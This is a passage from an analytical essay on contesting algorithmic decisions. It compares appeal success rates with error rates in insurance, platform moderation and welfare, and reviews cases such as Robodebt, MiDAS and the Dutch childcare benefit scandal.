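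This is a good reason to look at her case again, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The 30% describes how the agency builds its models. If it was correct to flag her, the agency's model was right however many others disagreed. The result also depends on her file being accurate. All 100 models would read the same merged record, and if that record is wrong, they might well agree on the wrong answer.

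### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. The claimant might meet this standard with a letter from the employer saying that she never worked there. The agency would then have to find out whose wages they were, which is reasonable because it holds the records. The standard still has to exclude some complaints. Most models make some mistakes, so if a mistake in a similar case were enough, almost everybody could demand a review.

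Huang and Grote reach much the same conclusion as Freiesleben and colleagues about wrong data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank could find the error more easily and reliably by asking her to check her record.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, but Huang and Grote argue that an applicant who learns that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can have enough to demand that the employer revoke the rejection. A method designed for recourse would leave this explanation out because applicants can't change their race, and an employer has its own reasons to prefer an explanation about work experience. The rejected applicant may also need many explanations.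 A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With n such characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, or 31 for five characteristics.

Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Many would need help choosing them. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can challenge the prediction only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected. Huang and Grote suggest that people get help from case workers who understand the law, the subject and the model. There is some evidence that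 people want this kind of help. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that people asked for help making sense of decisions, support in contesting them and clarity about who was responsible.

The two papers also make different assumptions about how an organisation will respond to a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and so has reason to welcome evidence that it misjudged someone. Huang and Grote expect the organisation to resist, because it could lose trust or money by admitting a mistake. Given the Post Office's treatment of its sub-postmasters, the second assumption seems safer for designing a procedure.

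### Where challenges fail

Evidence is also useless if nobody has to consider it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail, any of which could happen to the claimant with the merged record.

| What is missing | What happens to the claimant |
|---|---|
| An explanation | The agency stops her payments without giving a reason |
| Evidence | It mentions undeclared wages but will not show her the record |
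| A forum | She has the record, but nobody will hear her complaint |
| A standard | An official hears it, but no rule says what would clear her |
| A remedy | She wins, and the wages stay in her file |

Stewart argues that researchers and legislators have concentrated on the lack of explanations and neglected what else people need to contest a decision. To find out whether evidence matters, he collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, including lawsuits and regulators' investigations. A dispute could succeed through a judgment, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

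| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded 93% of the time, and those without it 9% of the time. Good explanations did not seem to make up for missing evidence. All four challengers who received detailed explanations but had no access lost, though four cases are too few to prove much.

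Stewart does not claim that access caused the success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, companies settle when the evidence looks bad, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases. Even if every ongoing case without access succeeded and every ongoing case with access failed, the success rate would still be higher with access (72%) than without it (64%).

His classification of the cases is a bigger weakness. He did it alone, and the number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one of his tables and 13 in others. In borderline cases he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. His measure of access therefore partly reflects how strong the case was. He also recorded full access in six failed American lawsuits against online platforms, and blames those failures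 on a law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. But courts dismissed *Force v. Facebook*, one of the six, before the plaintiffs could demand the company's internal records.

So an agency can't use these figures to estimate how many more claimants would succeed if it opened its files. The case for opening them does not depend on the figures, because the claimant cannot prove that the wages belong to someone else if she has never seen the wage records.

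### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Stewart proposes letting people test the system that scored their applications. Within 30 days of a decision, a person could ask for access to a copy of the system, submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see how the score changed. A large unexplained change would give her grounds for appeal.

Companies may object that this would expose their trade secrets. The test shows scores and not the formula, but someone who submits enough queries may be able to reconstruct the model from its outputs, so Stewart limits the number of queries. Huang and Grote also accept a limit, mainly to protect other people's private data, and concede that it lowers the chance of finding the relevant evidence.

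The limit does less to stop people from gaming the system. Suppose a fraudster wants to find the highest rent that avoids a flag, and it lies somewhere between €0 and €1,000. He can halve the range with each question and find the figure to the nearest euro in about ten questions. With 50 questions he could find five such thresholds, and he may need only one. Stewart recognises the danger and would have licensed representatives test fraud-detection systems for people instead of giving them direct access. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off can game a system more easily, so gaming could increase inequality.

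These objections are much weaker against showing the claimant her own record, which doesn't reveal how the score weighs each item. An agency may reasonably hide from a suspect that it knows about her second job while it is still investigating, but it has much less reason to do so by the time it stops her payments.

Checking records is also fairly cheap. Stewart estimates that answering a request for personal data under European law costs €15 to €50. If all 585 flagged claimants asked for their files, the agency would pay at most about €29,000 a year, compared with €117,000 to investigate every flag at €200 each. Case workers would cost more, as would training and checking 100 alternative models. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) warns that appeals against decisions made at this scale would overwhelm the courts. An agency could send all flagged claimants their records before stopping any payments,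 and keep expert help for the disputes that remained.

### Challenging the rule itself

Correcting records would not help most of the honest people the score flags, because their records are already correct. A hostel resident flagged for sharing an address may win her own case, but her real complaint is about the rule, under which the agency will flag her neighbour next month.

*Contestable AI by Design* (2023), by Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, defines contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", with a continuing relationship between the people who control a system and those affected by its decisions. The framework lists five system features, including human review on request and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system, and six practices for developers, including monitoring the system after launch. People could then dispute the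 choice of data or the threshold, even before the system made any decisions.

They would need a different kind of explanation for that. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) proposes that developers record what they chose when building a system and why. Hostel residents could then find out why the agency treats a shared address as suspicious and why it accepted a threshold at which more than five in six flags are wrong.

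Huang and Grote prefer their narrower definition because justifying a system's use on a whole population takes different information from disputing one decision. This distinction is useful when designing an appeal form. The wider framework is also harder to apply. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), which applied it to a fictional city vehicle, acknowledges that the framework has not been validated and offers practitioners little guidance. The study's interviews with 17 civil servants also raised the problem that residents who take part in a consultation may not represent the people the system affects.

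But if an agency adopted only the narrow definition, every hostel resident would have to clear her own name while the rule stayed the same. Separate procedures would suit the two kinds of complaint better, because an individual needs a quick answer about her own case, while a tenants' group that objects to the threshold needs statistics and a public hearing. In practice, individual complaints get more attention. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics and found that most treated contesting as something that happens after a decision, such as an appeal, rather than something to design into the system.

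### Whether appeals make decisions seem fairer

Experiments disagree about whether people think a decision is fairer when they can appeal. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) presented 267 people with an imaginary loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the study found no evidence that human oversight did, as *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also notes. Telling applicants that a human is involved may reassure them less than lawmakers expect.

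Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios got a different result in a 2020 experiment on social media moderation. None of the forms of appeal they tested made the decisions seem fairer than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to question the whole system, including its inconsistency and the idea of automating such decisions. An appeal limited to one decision may not satisfy someone who objects to the rule, which gives some support to the wider view of contestability. The experiments also differed in their settings, and people may expect less from a social media company than from a bank.

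The type of appeal also seems to matter. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a prompt review by a human in which they could take part. They said such a review was fair partly because it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome.

All three experiments measured opinions, and an agency could improve people's opinion of its procedure without correcting more mistakes. A claimant might leave a polite, prompt hearing convinced that it was fair, even though the official had only the merged record and confirmed the flag.

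## How often do challenges succeed, and do they change the system?

The share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the share of original decisions that were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample of the people affected. Organisations that hear appeals often publish the success rate, and both critics and defenders tend to treat it as the error rate of the original decisions.

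Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If 20% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 2% of the 900 rightly refused claimants do, the first group brings 20 appeals and the second brings 18. If the appeal body decides every case correctly, 20 of the 38 appeals succeed, or 53%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. The other 80 wrong refusals remain uncorrected.

In general, let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and b the share of rightly refused people who do. Then

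success rate = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b).

The agency can count appeals and successes, but it doesn't know e, a or b. It would also have seen 38 appeals and 20 successes if 500 of its refusals had been wrong and only 4% of the people wrongly refused, and 3.6% of the others, had appealed. In that case 480 errors would remain.

Successful appeals do set a minimum for the error rate, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) explain in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. When an organisation reverses a decision on the original evidence, it admits the decision was wrong, so 20 reversals show that at least 2% of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, however few people appealed. In the paper's hypothetical example, a platform removes a million posts, aims for at most 3% of removals to be wrong, and reverses 47,000 removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistakes.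 The method can't show that a system is good, since a low count may only mean that few people complained. It also fails when people win with new evidence, because the first decision may have been reasonable at the time. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison work for Meta and have not tried the method on real records.

### Private Medicare plans in the United States

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the American government pays to cover older and disabled people. Patients usually need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before expensive treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses the figures that insurers report to the government. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, but insurers fully or partly overturned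 80.7% of those.

Insurers therefore reversed about 9.3% of all denials, or 380,000. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the denials, so the figures don't show how many of those were wrong. KFF points out that some doctors leave out documents at first and send them with the appeal, so even the 9.3% may include reasonable denials. The data also don't show which requests an AI system reviewed, so we can't use them to judge whether AI makes more mistakes than people.

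A random sample of denials gives a better estimate of how many are wrong. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers had issued during one week of June 2019. In 13% of the sampled denials, the request met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurer should have approved it. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, so insurers reversed a little over 6% of all denials. If the 13% and 6% figures are roughly right, appeals corrected at most about half of the mistakes.

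The lawsuit against UnitedHealth over its nH Predict tool shows how easily people confuse the reversal rate among appeals with the error rate among all denials. The plaintiffs allege that the tool has a 90% error rate because more than nine in ten appealed denials are reversed, but they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Together, these figures show only that at least about two in every 1,000 denials were wrong. The true number could be much higher, but it can't be determined from the reversals.

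Appeal success rates differ widely between insurers. Kaiser patients appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, while Centene patients won 95.5% of theirs. Centene also had the second-highest denial rate, at 12.3%. Its first reviews may be careless, or it may concede to anyone who appeals. Even an insurer that concedes nearly every appeal can save money on the denials that patients don't appeal.

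### Content moderation in the EU

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms in about two years under the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that adds up the platforms' own reports, gives a reversal rate of 39.1% for 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025.

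In the same half-year, the eight largest social media platforms recorded 630 million moderation decisions in the EU's public database, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Even if all 45.3 million complaints had been about those decisions, users would have contested only about 7% of them.

In Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, a comparison of two kinds of removed posts shows how little a success rate can reveal.

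| | Cybersecurity | Hateful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,577,212 | 923,388 |
| Complaints | 41,393 | 197,216 |
| Posts restored after a complaint | 38,730 | 22,804 |
| Restored, as a share of complaints | 94% | 12% |
| Restored, as a share of removals | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Judged by complaints, Facebook seems to get almost everything wrong on cybersecurity and to be fairly reliable on hateful conduct. Judged by removals, the two are the same. Users complained about one in five removals for hateful conduct and about one in 38 for cybersecurity, perhaps because people whose posts Facebook calls hateful feel insulted, whether or not the label is right. (Some complaints concern posts removed in an earlier period, so the shares are approximate.)

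Meta also reports that it later restored 4.1% of everything its automated tools had acted on across Facebook and Instagram. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall figure is probably lower because it includes easier decisions, such as the automatic removal of fake accounts. Meta describes the rate as only a rough guide to accuracy, since some restored posts did break its rules and some mistakes go uncorrected.

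TikTok's figures are harder to reconcile. The company says that 97.6% of its automated removals in the second half of 2025 were accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. But the blog's figures imply that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, equal to 6% of the 112 million items it removed. Under the test that Agarwal and colleagues propose, this mismatch would be a reason to investigate. TikTok's figure may still be right, because the complaints may also concern suspended accounts or posts that TikTok refused to remove. Outsiders can't easily check the figures, and Trujillo and colleagues found that all eight platforms' reports had problems with consistency and completeness.

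Very few users go on to an independent dispute body. The blog reports 14,989 such cases in six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. The largest published caseload is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre made almost 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 and ruled for the user in 88% of them, but in most cases the user won by default because the platform had not sent the disputed material. When the Centre could examine the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 35% for suspended accounts, but the Centre had received the material in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases.

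A user can also win a dispute and still get nothing, because platforms do not have to follow these rulings. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from another dispute body, User Rights, where two of the authors work. TikTok's final treatment of the disputed material matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's matched in about 13%. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of TikTok cases and below 7% of Meta cases.

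### Who does not appeal

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burden of dealing with an agency into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A claimant has to find out that she can appeal and what the deadline is. She then has to collect documents and fill in forms, perhaps while ill or behind on her rent, and she may feel ashamed or afraid of making things worse. If the agency has stopped her payments, she has also lost money she would need for a lawyer.

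Some economists have argued that making appeals somewhat difficult is useful because it discourages people with weak claims. In the example with 1,000 refusals, the difficulty does discourage them, since people who were rightly refused are a tenth as likely to appeal as those who were wrongly refused, but four in five errors still go uncorrected.

Burdens can also screen out the wrong people. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) studied the closure of local US Social Security offices, which made it harder to apply for disability benefits but did not change who was entitled to them. The number of people receiving these benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, and the effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

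Giving people information about a benefit makes them more likely to enrol, and offering help with the application raises enrolment further. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) ran an experiment with older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food assistance but did not receive it. Within nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. However, the people who enrolled because of the experiment were less needy on average than those who enrolled anyway. The experiment concerned first applications, so it is only indirect evidence about appeals, which are usually harder.

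Organisations can affect how hard an appeal is to win, as well as how hard it is to file. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta makes it difficult for users to explain why they disagree with a decision. Meta denies breaking the law.

### Appeals written with AI

AI tools could make it easier to learn how to challenge a decision and to meet the requirements for doing so. A chatbot can explain a refusal letter, find the relevant rule and draft a reply in minutes. The best evidence that this works comes from *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2024), which analysed more than a million complaints about financial companies to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Complaints that appeared to be written with AI were more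 likely to win relief, and the paper's experiments suggest that clearer and more persuasive writing was part of the reason. However, software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and people who use AI may have stronger cases or be more persistent.

The evidence is weaker for health insurance. Claimable, an American company that drafts appeals with AI, has advertised a success rate above 80%, but Medicare Advantage patients achieve 80.7% overall. Claimable's customers have different insurers from those patients and ask for different treatments, so its tool may still help, but a success rate without a comparison group cannot show whether it does. The tool might do more good by persuading people to appeal when they would otherwise have given up.

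If AI makes appeals easier for everyone, the success rate could fall even as more wrong refusals are corrected. Suppose that 60% of the wrongly refused claimants in the example now appeal, along with 20% of the rightly refused. The agency receives 240 appeals instead of 38, and 60 succeed. The success rate drops from 53% to 25%, but the number of uncorrected errors also falls, from 80 to 40. A manager who looked only at the success rate might conclude that the agency's decisions had improved, or that most appellants were wasting its time.

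The extra work is real, though, and organisations may respond by restricting appeals. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that large platforms suspended users about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025 for filing complaints the platforms considered manifestly unfounded, with YouTube accounting for more than 90% of those suspensions. An AI tool also cannot supply a record that the agency withholds, and it may cite a nonexistent rule that a tired claimant fails to check.

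### Three systems that kept making the same mistake

A successful appeal corrects one decision, but the organisation may not correct other faulty ones. Three well-documented failures show how long organisations can avoid doing so.

| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | Childcare benefit, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 2015–2019 | 2013–2015 | About 2005–2019 |
| Rule | Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the agency used a yearly average | A mismatch with employers' records, or silence, could count as fraud | Parents who could not account for part of their costs repaid the whole year's benefit |
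| Burden of proof | Recipients had to disprove a debt, often with old payslips | Claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire | Parents had to document every payment |
| What ended it | A test case and a class action | A federal lawsuit | Journalists, members of parliament and a reversal by the top administrative court |
| Compensation | Refunds, A$112 million, then a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | Refunds and a $20 million settlement | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |

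Robodebt involved no AI. The agency divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The calculation counted her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$13,000 of income. Staff had previously checked such mismatches with employers, but under Robodebt the recipient had to explain them. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

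People who appealed could win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in five cases that an average could not prove a debt. The rulings did not bind the agency in other cases, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The agency could have appealed to a higher level and received a public ruling, but it accepted each loss and kept sending debt notices. The government did not reappoint Carney when his term ended that year. The scheme collapsed only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a local government employee, was unlawful.

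Michigan's MiDAS was also mostly a set of fixed rules. It spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter across every week of that quarter, so people who had worked for only part of it seemed to have been paid while unemployed. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and could record fraud if the person did not reply. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

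Many people learned of the accusation only when the money disappeared, after the 30-day deadline for an appeal. Michigan later reviewed about 63,000 fraud findings and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by MiDAS alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had taken part. The findings involving employees were wrong less often, but a 44% error rate in accusing people of fraud is still indefensible.

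The Dutch case involved AI, but human policy caused most of the harm. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials then made the decisions, under a rule that would have been harsh without any software. A parent who could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her childcare costs might have to return €10,000. Staff also treated minor mistakes as signs of fraud and stopped payments to whole groups of families who used the same childcare agency.

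Dutch parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years before reversing its position in October 2019. Until then, the low success rate of appeals would have suggested that the tax authority was deciding correctly. An appeal body that applies the same wrong rule as the agency will confirm the agency's mistakes.

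### Other routes to repair

Class actions remove some of these weaknesses. An agency can cancel one person's debt to keep a judge from ruling on the scheme, as Australia's did in a test case before Amato's, but settling with several hundred thousand people individually is much harder. Claimants can also share the cost of lawyers and experts, as the sub-postmasters did in the Horizon litigation, and a class action can include people who would never have appealed. But class actions are slow. The main one over MiDAS began in 2015, and a court approved the settlement that ended it in 2024. A settlement may also leave the legal question undecided and the agency's documents secret.

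Ombudsmen are free to use and can investigate a pattern without waiting for each person to complain. The Dutch ombudsman correctly identified the problem in August 2017, when he reported on more than 200 families whose payments the tax authority had stopped, and recommended compensation. The government could ignore him and did so for more than two years. Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in the same year but concentrated on clearer letters and better service. The public inquiry later found that officials had misled the ombudsman about legal doubts that went back to 2014. An ombudsman therefore needs full access to an agency's records, and the agency should at least have to respond publicly to recommendations by a deadline.

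Inquiries with legal powers to demand documents are best at finding out who knew what, and they help to establish responsibility and win compensation. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its evidence gave lawyers grounds to reopen the class action, which led to the extra A$475 million. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. But inquiries rarely come in time to stop the harm. The Robodebt commission reported in 2023, almost four years after the scheme had collapsed.

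Mandatory error reporting could work sooner. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of learning of them. But somebody has to recognise the incident first. Robodebt's managers, MiDAS's operators and the Dutch tax authority treated their systems as working more or less as intended, so a duty to report malfunctions might have produced no reports.

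A duty to re-examine a random sample of decisions would not depend on anyone noticing a fault or making a complaint. The US Department of Labor has required states to do this for refused unemployment claims since 2001. That programme was running throughout the MiDAS period, but MiDAS mostly accused people who had already received benefits, so a sample of refused claims did not cover the decisions that could do the most harm. Checking also does not always improve decisions. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly picked 5% to 10% of its draft rulings for a quality review, and a study cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that the review made no appreciable difference to how often a higher court sent cases back.

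Agencies should have to act on the results of such checks and of appeals. A legislature could require an agency to declare in advance what share of wrong decisions it will tolerate, and to stop automated decisions of that type if a sample or the number of reversals shows that it has exceeded the limit. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on accuracy but does not define the term or make them set a target. A second rule could require an agency that loses a case like Carney's on a point of law to either appeal or search its records for everyone in the same position and reopen their cases. If Australia had had that rule in 2017, the agency could not have quietly accepted its defeats and carried on as before.
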